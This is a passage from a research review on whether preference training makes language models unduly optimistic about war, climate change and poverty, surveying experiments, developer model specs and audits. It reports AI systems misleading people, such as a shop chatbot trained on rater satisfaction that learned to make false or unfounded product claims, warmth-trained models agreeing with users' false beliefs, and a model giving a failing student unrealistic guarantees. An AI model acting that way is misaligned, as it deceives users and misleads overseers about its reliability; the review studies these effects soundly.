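This keeps agreement at its level before preference training. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, it also keeps the model closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. In the two-answer example, λ would be 0.20, equal to the reward gap, and the share of hopeful answers would return to 50%. Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not train a model with the method. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

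### From agreement to optimism

The same mathematics applies to optimism. For framing, g is 1 for a hopeful answer and 0 for a sober one. For forecasts, g is the stated chance of peace, which also has fixed bounds. The average forecast will then rise if answers that give peace a higher chance tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). The result about rater bias also applies, because its proof requires only that answers fall into two groups.

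We can't assume these measurements apply to optimism. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers repeating users' mistakes on trivia questions may not do the same for hopeful forecasts about war. The reasons for the bias may also differ. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Raters who favour supportive answers might well favour hopeful ones too. But raters who favour answers that match their own views could reward pessimism about society if they are pessimistic about it themselves.

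A reward for hopeful answers should also be easier to detect in a model's average forecast than a reward for agreeing with users. Rewarding hope makes forecasts more optimistic on every prompt, while rewarding agreement makes them more optimistic for hopeful users and more pessimistic for gloomy ones, so its effects partly cancel.

The correction is the hardest part to transfer to optimism about hard problems. Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only where the user's belief is false, which is easy to establish for a trivia question. Nobody can yet check whether a war will end next year, so a penalty on hopeful answers would also penalize justified ones. The correction would also only keep optimism from increasing, so any excess the model had before this stage would remain.

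### A test with shopping advice

The closest experiment to a direct test of whether preference training encourages rosy claims used a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise customers who could not see the products' features. A larger Llama model, standing in for human raters, picked the better of two conversations before it was shown whether the purchase had met the customer's needs. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' benefit fell and eventually turned negative. The small models had learned to exaggerate good features and play down bad ones.

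A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), controlled what the chatbot knew about the one feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often a Llama-3-8b chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
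| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The odds of a false or unfounded claim increased most when the chatbot had no information. This is worrying for forecasts, which are always made before the outcome is known.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim. These estimates changed less than the claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. If forecasts behave the same way, a model could write that peace is coming but still give a sensible 10% when asked for a probability, and a test that collects only probabilities would miss the problem.

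This is strong evidence that preference training can make claims too rosy, but only when the rater judges immediate satisfaction and cannot check the facts, and the training has no other purpose. The claims were about existing products, so it is uncertain whether forecasts about society would change as much.

### Training on tone can change claims

In the shop, raters rewarded whole conversations, including the false claims in them. Training could also change a model's factual claims even if raters liked only a warm tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a change of tone can have this effect.

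They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply more warmly while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training, to teach five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says that the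 Earth is flat, and the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

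A possible explanation is that people who write warmly often soften the truth and hesitate to contradict others. A model that learns to write warmly may also learn these habits, even if its training examples are accurate. Similarly, a model that learns a hopeful tone could also start giving good outcomes higher probabilities.

The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't show that preference training makes models too optimistic. The researchers counted errors without separating optimistic ones from pessimistic ones, and some errors, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory, aren't optimistic. They also trained the models to imitate warm example answers, which complicates the hypothesis. If imitation is enough to distort claims, some excess optimism could enter a model before any rater compares two answers.

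### Raters who check, and rewards for being right

Preference training can also make models more accurate. Raters in the public collections favoured accuracy more strongly than optimism, and the reward models scored the correction above the mistake on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. Whether accuracy outweighs optimism depends a good deal on what raters can see.

In the shop experiment, Liang and colleagues repeated the training but simulated the customer's purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. Raters could now see when a chatbot had promised a feature the product lacked. Customers benefited more as training went on, and the chatbot began to admit when no product met the request. The simulated outcomes can be imperfect as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence them, because then the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

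For a question about war or climate change, a model would have to simulate the outcome, and that model might be too optimistic itself. Training on past forecasting questions avoids this problem, but what the trained model learns from forecasting may not carry over to its prose.

Training on tasks with checkable answers might help indirectly. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a task from politeness research in which someone comments on a friend's cake, poem or presentation. The study estimated from the models' word choices how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came across as more informative and less kind than other models from the same companies. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that training on checkable tasks caused this.

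Murthy and colleagues also followed two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through preference training. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of the run. Models trained on the human choices in HH-RLHF gave more weight to kindness than those trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from language models. But the starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm. That fits the formula, which multiplies each old probability by some factor to get the new one.

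### Blandness instead of cheer

Some evidence suggests that preference training makes models bland rather than cheerful. Krasitskii and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news stories, then measured how much emotional tone varied between summaries. They report that variance was 30% to 40% lower after preference training with a reward model than after imitation alone, and 25% to 30% lower after direct preference optimisation. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-trained ones more neutral.

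Their explanation is less convincing. They attribute the flatter summaries to the KL penalty, and in their results a stronger penalty goes with flatter summaries. With a reward model, variance fell from 0.210 to 0.184 at β = 0.05, and to 0.073 at β = 0.2. The formula implies the opposite, since a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more expressive starting point. Lower variance alone doesn't show neutrality, because a model that sounded mildly upbeat about everything would have it too. The human ratings are better evidence of neutrality, but they come from a very small sample.

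In another experiment, the starting model limited how much emotion training could add. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, used direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3.1-8B to write with a requested degree of pleasantness, from −1 to +1. The model moved in the right direction but only about a quarter as far as requested. When they asked for +1, the answers averaged about 0.19. The training pairs came from the model's own answers, which were rarely extreme, so few pairs contained a strongly emotional answer to prefer. Sampling more answers with more randomness, and requesting extremes more often, raised the average to about 0.38.

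The same limit should apply to hope. If a model's forecasts for the civil war range from 5% to 20%, raters' preference for hopeful answers may pull them towards 20%, but it is unlikely to produce 60%. The limit helps little if the model already gives rosy answers occasionally. Training raised the shop chatbot's rate of false claims about missing features from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Neutral wording can make grim news sound more hopeful. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of American news articles by the AI tools in three web browsers. Of the articles with a negative tone, 34.8% received a more neutral summary, while only 8.8% of neutral articles received a more negative one. The summaries removed or weakened the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it. The study covered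 finished products, so it can't show whether preference training caused the softening. It also measured tone, and a summary can drop a reporter's anger about a war without making peace seem more likely.

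## The hopeful manner developers ask for, and what it does to readers

A chatbot's answers may be hopeful partly because its developer asked for hopefulness. Developers write down how they want their models to behave, and they train models on those documents as well as on raters' choices. If a document calls for a hopeful manner, a hopeful answer about the civil war is partly a design decision, which may or may not help readers.

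### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI publishes instructions for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The version of 27 October 2025 has a section headed "Be rationally optimistic" (OpenAI, 2025), which asks for a model that is practical and reasonable but also "generally hopeful and positive". According to the section, the model should take inspiration from humanity's history of innovation, in which progress and technology have "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". But the model needn't put a cheerful spin on things, and it shouldn't sugar-coat them or soften its replies too much.

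In the section's only example, a user has been sketching for a while and is still bad at faces. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model agrees that faces are hard, then suggests spending a few sessions on eyes alone, studying the basic proportions of the skull and working from photographs or a mirror. It rejects a reply in which the model bets that the user is better than they think, labeling it "Overly optimistic, and thus unhelpful".

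The approved reply doesn't estimate the chance that the user will ever draw a good face. It is hopeful only in its framing, while the rejected reply makes an unsupported claim about the user's skill. So OpenAI asks for hopeful framing and forbids one kind of unwarranted optimism, which is a reasonable combination. The sentence about progress is harder to keep within those limits because it describes how the world tends to go. A model that learned it as a general lesson might apply it to a war or climate change, where long-run growth in abundance is weak evidence about the next twelve months.

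Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI rules out a false forecast. A user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI classes the answer "she surely will" as a white lie, which it bans by default. The approved reply makes no prediction about her response and offers help with rebuilding trust.

### A default against percentages

OpenAI lists predictions among the things a model should be uncertain about. It wants the model to express that uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them.

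This makes answers readable, but it also removes the 10% estimate, the only part of the two civil war replies that showed they agreed. The hopeful reply would be left with a phrase such as "peace might come". "Might" is true at both 10% and 45%, so readers have to guess the probability from the framing, and a hopeful framing will presumably raise their guess even though nothing in the reply is false.

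Researchers who study optimism in language models usually ask for probabilities, which turns off the default hopeful manner. Their results therefore describe how models respond when asked for a number, but most people chatting with a model about a war never ask for one.

Another rule, from OpenAI, could make models less hopeful. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last. If a war has a 10% chance of ending within the year, a flat "no" to whether it will end by then will be right nine times in ten. A judge that applied the ranking once the outcome was known would usually reward the flat "no" over a careful forecast that gave peace some chance.

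### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has since replaced this version with one organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had removed "love humanity" and "be curious". Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style.

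OpenAI has probably retired "Be rationally optimistic" too, judging by the other personality sections in its group. The default against percentages is a different case, because OpenAI had placed it with the rules on honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the new honesty value as including truthfulness about what the model is uncertain of, which the model could express with or without numbers.

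Two other changes are relevant to unwarranted optimism. In the new document, according to Constantin, OpenAI tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks how to plan a return home "now that the war is ending" is relying on such a premise.

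The new text does not change models that OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and most published research on optimism tested models from the years when OpenAI asked its models to be hopeful.

### Anthropic and the others

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the final authority on its vision for its model, Claude. It warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The version published in January 2026 has no general instruction to be hopeful, but it has an explicit one about calibration, which is that Claude should avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also rules out white lies and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

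Anthropic does let Claude comfort people. In its example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that the grief reflects how much they cared. Claude may choose what to emphasise, provided the result isn't deceptive. The hopeful civil war reply would therefore be acceptable as long as it keeps the 10% figure.

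In its constitution, Anthropic also expresses hope that models like Claude might help defeat diseases, make energy clean and abundant, and lift billions of people out of poverty. These hopes aren't rules about tone, but a model trained on the document is still exposed to them, and poverty and energy are among the subjects where an optimistic bias would matter most.

Other developers offer less to compare. In the main audit of these documents, Google's nearest counterpart was a list of 23 rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to issue such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

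### From a document to a habit

A written principle can enter training through example answers or through judgements of answers. In 2022, Anthropic described a method that uses both, called constitutional AI. In the first stage, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model to imitate the rewritten version. In the second stage, a model acts as the rater and picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better. OpenAI has described a related method for its reasoning models, mainly for safety rules, in which a judge model reads the relevant rules and scores the answers. It is unclear how much either company relies on such methods to shape personality.

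The effect of a passage like "Be rationally optimistic" depends on whether it is applied through example answers or an automated judge. Someone writing example answers can imitate the drawing reply, including its silence about the user's prospects. An automated judge has to score each answer against the whole passage. Hopeful wording and practical steps are easy to detect, but sugar-coating is much harder because detecting it requires an accurate picture of how bad things are. On a question about next year's war, a judge may therefore enforce the instruction to be hopeful more reliably than the limit on sugar-coating. The Meta experiment suggests that this worry is realistic, since models trained with judges told to value supportiveness agreed inappropriately more often.

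Training on ratings sometimes overrides a developer's written rules. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed this to poor weighting of feedback signals.

Tone also shifts from month to month. The release notes for one line of ChatGPT models describe a more conversational personality in January 2026, a "more measured and grounded" tone in February and fewer unnecessary caveats in March. OpenAI presented the March change as a direct response to user feedback. Some caveats are unnecessary, but in an answer about a ceasefire, the caveat may be where the reader learns of the four earlier failures.

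### An audit, and a promise of success

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models follow their developers' own documents. They split three documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and the 23 Sparrow rules. For each statement, GPT-4.1 generated situations that would test it and turned them into prompts. It then answered the prompts itself and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the ratings so that some would draw good answers and others bad ones. They gave the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers. Judge models then assessed whether each answer complied with its statement.

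For the main result, each company's own model both wrote the answers and judged them, on the theory that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules in its own judgment. Compliance was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce some failures, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because each company faced a different set of rules. Each statement was tested with only 20 prompts, so a single answer changes a model's score on rational optimism by five percentage points.

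The paper's opening example concerns the rule on rational optimism. A student who kept failing, with finals a week away, wanted an encouraging comment on a social media post. GPT-4.1 assured the student that anyone who stayed hopeful was bound to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered more balanced encouragement. Ahmed and colleagues count GPT-4.1's reply as a violation because it made unrealistic guarantees.

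This case is weaker evidence of an optimistic habit than it looks, because the student asked GPT-4.1 to guarantee success and not to mention any steps that might help. OpenAI gives the optimism section "user" authority, which means a user can explicitly override it. On that reading, GPT-4.1 broke one paragraph of the document but followed the document as a whole, and the judges were given only that paragraph. The reply shows that GPT-4.1 would give false hope when asked to. Testing whether it gives false hope unasked would require a student who simply asked about the exam.

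The audit contains another example of judges reading a rule too narrowly. OpenAI had told its models to prevent imminent harm, but also to keep to generic advice and disclaimers. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, the thing most likely to save someone whose heart has stopped. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, and point out that developers increasingly use rules like this one as rewards in training. A judge that read "generally hopeful and positive" as literally could reward a lot of cheerfulness that OpenAI never wanted.

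### The case for hopeful answers

Developers have good reasons to want hope in an answer. People who ask about a hard problem often want to do something about it. For someone deciding whether to donate to a relief fund, news that two roads have reopened is more useful than news of a fourth failed ceasefire. An answer that lists only failures is also selective. Sharot's survey figures suggest that many readers are already pessimistic about society. If a reader thinks that nothing ever improves, a true account of what has improved makes their view more accurate.

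A person who believes that a problem is hopeless has no reason to work on it, and if enough people believe this, the problem may go unsolved because too few of them tried.

Part of the defence is that some outcomes depend on what people expect. The philosopher William James gave the example of a climber who has to leap across a gap and is more likely to make it if he believes he can. In such cases the evidence doesn't support a single probability of success before anyone gives a forecast. If q(p) is the chance of success once people have been told that the chance is p, then an honest forecast is one that remains correct after people have heard it, so that q(p) = p.

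Suppose a chatbot tells a student that their chance of passing an exam is p, and hearing this makes their actual chance q(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p (the numbers are invented). The honest forecast is 50%, because a student who hears it has a 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 chance of passing. If the chatbot says 70% instead, the student works harder and the chance becomes 66%. That forecast is four points too high, but it makes the student 16 points more likely to pass than the honest one does, which would tempt anyone who cares about the student to exaggerate.

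The civil war is different because one reader's confidence has no measurable effect on it. For that reader, a forecast of 30% is 20 points too high, without making peace more likely. Even if the chatbot's optimism reached the whole country, negotiators included, and the relationship were q(p) = 0.08 + 0.2p, a forecast of 30% would raise the chance of peace only from 10% to 14%, leaving the forecast 16 points too high. Meanwhile, other people would use the forecast to make plans. A family might give up a lease abroad to go home, or an aid agency might order less food for the winter. The student has decisions of that kind too, such as whether to pay for a resit, but far fewer of them.

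So the argument from effort is strong for personal goals and weak for most of the subjects where people suspect models of being too optimistic. Climate change is in between, because the outcome depends on what billions of people do but hardly at all on what any one person does.

### What hope does to people who read it

The defence also assumes that hope makes people act. Some experiments on climate messages have tested this, and the results don't support a simple rule.

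The largest study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, and frightening, gloomy messages raised sharing the most, by 12.1%. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several, including the gloomy messages, reduced it.

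The results give each side some support. People shared the gloomy message widely, but it didn't get them to do more work, which fits the claim that despair reduces effort. However, one of the 11 messages came close to hopeful framing, with examples of successful collective action such as the recovery of the ozone layer, and it wasn't the best on any of the four measures. A developer who judged messages by how widely people shared them would choose the gloomy one, though none of the 11 led people to plant more trees than no message did.

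Hornsey and Fielding (2016) made a more direct comparison in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, giving some participants an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions and others a pessimistic one. The optimistic message lowered people's sense of risk and their distress, and it motivated them less than the pessimistic message did. It also didn't make them feel more able to help, although its defenders had predicted it would.

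*The motivating function of thinking about the future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) followed people with personal goals: graduates looking for work, students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam and patients about to have a hip replaced. Those who judged success likely tended to try harder and do better, while those who enjoyed positive daydreams about success tended to do worse. The first result doesn't show that generous forecasts help, because the study didn't assign the expectations, and people who expect to do well often have grounds for it, such as having done well before. A chatbot that raises people's expectations without such grounds may not improve their effort or results. The cheerful comment GPT-4.1 wrote for the failing student, which included no steps, seems closer to a positive daydream.

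These studies undermine the assumption that a more hopeful answer is automatically more useful, but they used messages and thoughts that no chatbot had produced, and they didn't compare warranted with unwarranted optimism.

### When encouragement feels dismissive

Hopeful replies can also hurt the people they are meant to help. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) examines supportive replies that come across as dismissive, minimising or unrealistically optimistic. It compares real conversations from Reddit with replies that language models wrote in the same contexts, covering both mild topics (relationship tension and general advice) and severe ones (grief and anxiety). The models were more prone than people to this misplaced positivity, particularly in the severe conversations.

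The study analysed the wording of replies, so it doesn't show how much harm they did. The pattern still matters because some people who ask about hard problems are living through them. A student writing an essay may welcome a list of peace initiatives, but someone whose brother is in the besieged city could read the same list as a sign that the assistant hasn't understood the question. That person could feel brushed off even if the reply included an accurate estimate of 10%, so calibration alone doesn't prevent this harm.

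Wrong forecasts can also do a less obvious harm by making people distrust the assistant. If it has told them several times that peace is close, and peace hasn't come, they may not believe the assistant when it has good news.

### Hope that needs no false probability

Several kinds of hope are compatible with an honest forecast. The simplest comes from reporting real progress. If local groups have reopened two roads, a model can say so however unlikely peace is, though it misleads readers if it leaves out a third road that has closed since.

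A model can also offer hope conditionally, as in "Peace is unlikely this year, but if the neighbouring state's guarantee holds through the spring, the chance roughly doubles." This gives the reader something to watch for and work towards. The conditional estimate needs evidence like any other, and the model should also say how likely the condition is, because readers may otherwise remember only the better number.

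A third kind of hope concerns what a person can achieve whether or not the larger problem gets solved. A donation can feed a family through the winter even if the war goes on for another decade. This is probably the most useful hope an assistant can offer on such subjects, because it gives people a reason to make an effort without changing the forecast. The advice in the drawing reply to practise eyes before noses is similar.

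Finally, people can hope for things they think unlikely. A family can long for peace, and keep a suitcase packed for the journey home, while believing that the chance of peace this year is one in ten. An assistant can openly share that hope without changing the estimate. But it would be dishonest to treat the strength of the wish as evidence, or to say only "it might happen" when the family needs an estimate to decide about its lease.

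## How models describe war, inequality and climate change

Researchers have studied in some detail what chatbots write about climate change, but they have done less work on chatbots' advice about armed conflict and very little on what chatbots write about poverty and inequality. Most of these researchers were looking for political caution or bad advice rather than optimism. Their results are still relevant, because advice about a problem often implies something about the chance of solving it. But many of the researchers asked for solutions, and a model asked "What is the best solution?" will dwell on solutions even if it would give the problem little chance of being solved.

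### Small steps on the environment

Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, led an early study, *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* (2025). It tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2, all now several generations old. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) describes the method. The researchers wrote 14 prompts about a problem's definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions, and used them for nine environmental problems, including climate change, deforestation and marine plastic. Three researchers separately put every prompt to every chatbot, which produced 1,512 answers. They coded the answers for kinds of bias described in earlier studies and counted how often particular words appeared.

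The chatbots mostly proposed modest measures. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven lists greener technology and public education among the most common, and says the chatbots avoided ideas such as rethinking endless economic growth. They blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

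One of these findings comes close to unwarranted optimism. Van der Ven was surprised by how often the chatbots recommended public awareness, "despite the overwhelming evidence suggesting that public awareness doesn't work". If that reading of the evidence is right, a chatbot that offers awareness campaigns as a solution to climate change implies that they are more likely to succeed than they are. The other findings look more like political caution, since an answer that leaves out investors may give a poor account of who is responsible but makes no prediction.

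### The same question before and after post-training

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) is more useful here because it compares base models with tuned ones. The researchers asked models from eight open families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, for one-sentence descriptions of, for example, "the best concrete solution" to the climate crisis. They varied the wording to make 64 prompts and ran each prompt 50 times on each model. They then used a language model to pick out the key terms in the answers and sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand.

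Post-training made models much more likely to mention renewable energy. The odds of mentioning it were about 45 times as high in the large tuned models as in the small base models. For example, if 20% of the small base models' answers mentioned renewables, about 92% of the large tuned models' answers would. Models became less likely to mention alternative economic systems, social or political change, and nuclear energy. The odds of mentioning nuclear energy fell to about a seventh of their earlier level.

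Peter and colleagues also tested four cheap, fast models that were on sale in early 2026, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. These mostly followed the same pattern, which was often more extreme, with some topics appearing in nearly every answer and others in almost none. However, they mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often than the earlier tuned models did. How post-training affects the frequency of a topic therefore seems to depend on the developer and the year.

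The study measured which solutions the models named, so it provides little evidence of how hopeful they were. Recommending renewable energy doesn't imply that the world will build enough of it. The prompts also encouraged hopeful framing, since they asked for a one-sentence solution and some versions assumed that someone can "resolve the climate crisis".

A few of the published examples suggest a change in outlook. When asked how to survive climate change, the base version of Qwen3-8B generated a warning that temperatures would rise 4 degrees by the end of the century and thousands of species would die off. The tuned version's answer recommended solar and wind power and contained no warning. But the base version's warning was unreliable, since it attributed the warming mainly to eating meat. The base version of Olmo 3 gave an answer that proposed a different economic system and described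 all other solutions as short-term politics, while the tuned version's answer recommended a reinforced concrete building.

That last answer points to a problem with the prompts, which all contained the word "concrete". Low-carbon concrete and fly ash, which builders mix into cement, are among the typical keywords of another topic. Some of the shift towards technology may therefore come from models interpreting "concrete" as the building material.

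### Why modest advice can be pessimistic

Modest advice from a chatbot can reflect the pessimistic assumption that large steps are impossible, as well as the complacent assumption that small steps are enough.

Suppose a government wants to halve child poverty within ten years. A modest package of tax credits has a 90% chance of becoming law and, if it does, a 10% chance of reaching the target, so its overall chance of success is 9%. A sweeping reform has a 15% chance of becoming law and, if it does, a 70% chance of reaching the target, or 10.5% overall. On these invented figures, the sweeping reform is slightly more likely to succeed.

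One model might still recommend the tax credits because it puts their chance of working once they are law at 40%, which is far too optimistic. Another might recommend them because it puts the sweeping reform's chance of becoming law at 5%, which is too pessimistic and cuts the reform's overall chance of success to 3.5%. The two would write much the same recommendation. A third might recommend the tax credits without estimating the odds, because its developer trained it to avoid controversial proposals.

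More recent evidence also shows caution about new policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when the question presented it as new. The merits of the trade-off can't explain that gap. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind in advice about recipes or home heating, which is some evidence for political caution over a general dislike of change. Still, choosing a policy isn't the same as predicting its results, and the chatbots may have had no view on whether the new policy would work.

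We can find out which explanation is right by asking models for the estimates separately. In the poverty example, we would ask how likely each policy is to become law and how likely it is to work if it passes. None of the studies of climate advice did this.

### Worried answers to survey questions

Surveys suggest that models emphasize the threat of climate change when someone asks about it directly, so they don't seem to be simply optimistic about it.

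Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seventeen of the questions are used to calculate two scores from 0 to 10. One score covers feelings, such as worry about the environment that later generations will inherit. The other covers beliefs, including whether solving environmental problems requires a fundamental change in how people live and run the economy. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both, and four scored below on both. The difference is modest, since 22 of the 31 models were within one standard deviation of the German average.

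*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' views on sustainable investing with people's, reports more extreme results. Every model listed, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, described itself as very or extremely concerned about climate change in all 100 of its answers. In the comparison survey of people, 49% were that concerned.

These results count against the idea that tuned models play down climate change, but they don't rule out optimism, because someone can be extremely worried about a problem and still overestimate the chance of solving it. Models may also pick the worried answer because people approve of it. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models give slightly more socially approved answers than real respondents.

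The German study also contains a hint of optimism. Kunkel and colleagues asked each model how much economic damage a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and how much emitting it should cost. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. A damage estimate that is too low is optimistic in the sense used here.

However, the agency's figure depends on how heavily it weighs losses to future generations, and other defensible weightings give different figures. Eleven models gave answers of 100 euros or less, roughly in line with permit prices in the European Union's carbon market, which averaged about 73 euros in 2025. Those models may have repeated a price from their training data. Kunkel and colleagues are also wary of the money questions because some answers changed enormously with the wording.

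The attitudes expressed in the models' answers also varied with how users described themselves. When the prompt began with a line such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation", the two scores together moved by an average of 1.93 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2. Users who introduce themselves differently may therefore get rather different accounts of how serious climate change is.

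### Advice in a conflict

The best evidence on war comes from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation that supports peace negotiations and political transitions. In June 2025, IFIT gave six free chatbots three requests for advice based on its work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). Two teams of five reviewers scored the 18 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

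The reviewers used ten criteria drawn from professional standards. For each one, IFIT gave 10 points for a "strong yes", 5 for "yes", none for "no" and −5 for "strong no", so an answer could score from −50 to 100. The pass mark was 50, and the average score was 26.7.

In IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025), the chatbots averaged highest on putting local people first (5.7 out of 10) and suggesting accompanying measures (5.2). Their lowest averages were 2.2 for pointing out risks and planning for what might go wrong, 0.2 for checking the context and 0.1 for checking the user's goals.

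The risk score is the one relevant to optimism. One chatbot told a civic leader to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" in an active conflict zone, without warning that this could be fatal. Such advice is too optimistic about the plan's safety, but it doesn't imply that the war will end soon.

The two lowest scores reflect a failure to ask about the user's situation, rather than optimism. Several chatbots asked only whether the user wanted a draft of a statement or manifesto. One recommended forming a coalition across ethnic groups in Aleppo without asking whether that was timely or safe. A pessimistic adviser could be just as careless. Preference training might still encourage this carelessness, because raters usually compare finished answers, and a reply that asks three questions can look less helpful than one that offers a plan.

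To test whether a better prompt would help, IFIT repeated the Syrian and Mexican requests with the same six chatbots, adding a paragraph that told them to follow basic conflict-resolution practice. According to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025), the average score rose by 17.3 points. The score for risks went from 2.19 to 5.80, for context from 0.18 to 4.65 and for goals from 0.06 to 2.82. ChatGPT's score rose from 24.8 to 59.7.

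Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because IFIT had based the new paragraph on its own scoring criteria. The comparison is also uneven, because the original scores included the Sudanese request and the new ones did not. Even so, the chatbots could evidently describe many of the dangers they left out by default, since they mentioned them when told to. Similarly, the claims that Liang and colleagues' shop chatbot made to customers became much more optimistic than its own probability estimates.

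A year later, IFIT repeated the original test with the latest versions of the same chatbots. The table gives the scores from IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

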